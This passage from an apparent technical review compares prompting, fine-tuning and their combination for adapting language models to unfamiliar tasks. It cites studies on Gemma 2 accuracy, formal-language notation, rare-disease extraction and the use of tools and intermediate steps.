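Unlike prompting, fine-tuning can change what the model knows. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on 23 difficult tasks. The combination fine-tunes the model on few-shot prompts and also gives it demonstrations when it answers. The table shows average accuracy for three sizes of Gemma 2.

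| Labelled examples | Method | 2B (%) | 9B (%) | 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning with 30 examples, but fine-tuning was clearly ahead with about 150, because prompting hardly improved with more data. Combining the two worked best throughout, so a team that can train its model can use both.

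Fine-tuning normally requires a separate set of cases for choosing settings such as the number of training rounds. Bornschein and colleagues avoided setting cases aside by testing the model on each new case before training on it. They used the average result to find which settings worked best, and still trained on every case.

The gap was largest on the task of tracking whether a running count was even or odd over 20 binary digits. Gemma 2 27B struggled to reach 2% accuracy with 300 demonstrations in the prompt. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and combining fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt required only about 30. A model can therefore learn a rule by fine-tuning on a small dataset even when it can't learn that rule from a prompt.

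For translation from English into Kurdish and Bemba, however, the combination was only slightly better than prompting, and fine-tuning made translation into English slightly worse. For Efik, prompting with selected pairs had also done slightly better than fine-tuning. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study by Trad and Chehab in which retrieved examples beat fine-tuning at finding security flaws in code.

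In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) varied coverage more directly. They invented formal languages and tested whether models assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error. They wrote each grammar in three versions, using numbers, Latin letters or tokens that barely appeared in pre-training. Prompting Qwen2.5 7B worked worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of symbols.

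This supports the coverage hypothesis for a task's notation, since the grammar stayed the same. It also suggests that a simple change may help with a private language that uses strange symbols. The prompt could replace the symbols with common words, and the answer could then be converted back. This is an inference, because the study didn't test translating between notations. The replacement words would also have to fit their new meaning, or they might suggest the wrong operation.

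Fine-tuning may also be the better choice when a rare task resembles a common one. In the number-sorting experiment, Confavreux and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy. But prompting biased the model more towards answering a familiar question, which of the two numbers is larger, and this bias was still detectable after 200 examples per class.

### Documentation, smaller steps and tools

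Documentation is worth trying before more demonstrations when the missing information is a rule that someone can write down. In the rare-disease study, adding definitions and warnings about common mistakes raised the zero-shot F1 score from 61.4 to 70.2 for rare diseases and from 9.0 to 23.0 for symptoms. The same additions lowered the score for signs from 39.2 to 27.8. Adding two retrieved disease descriptions to the full instructions also lowered the rare-disease score by about 11 points.

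Ge and colleagues likewise found that general medical background sometimes made results worse. They got large gains by combining several additions, including a description of the dataset, its most frequent terms, a summary of the model's earlier errors and solved examples. The error summary takes little work and only a few labelled cases. A team can run the model on them, note recurring mistakes, add a general warning to the prompt, and then test the new prompt on other cases. The wording should stay the same in every prompt, because a consistent instruction does less harm than a changing one if the model misinterprets it at first.

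If the model can do each step of a task but not the whole task, the demonstrations should show the intermediate results. The experiments with arithmetic rules showed that this only works when the model knows the steps, so the team can test each step separately on a few cases. For a private programming language, a model might first write the program in Python and then translate it one operation at a time.

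Tools deserve priority when the answer is easy to check but long or awkward to write. In Brainfuck, working helper code helped far more than written advice. For a private programming language, a few dozen solved programs may therefore be more useful as tests for a small library or translator than as demonstrations. No study has compared these two uses of the same programs, so this too is an inference.
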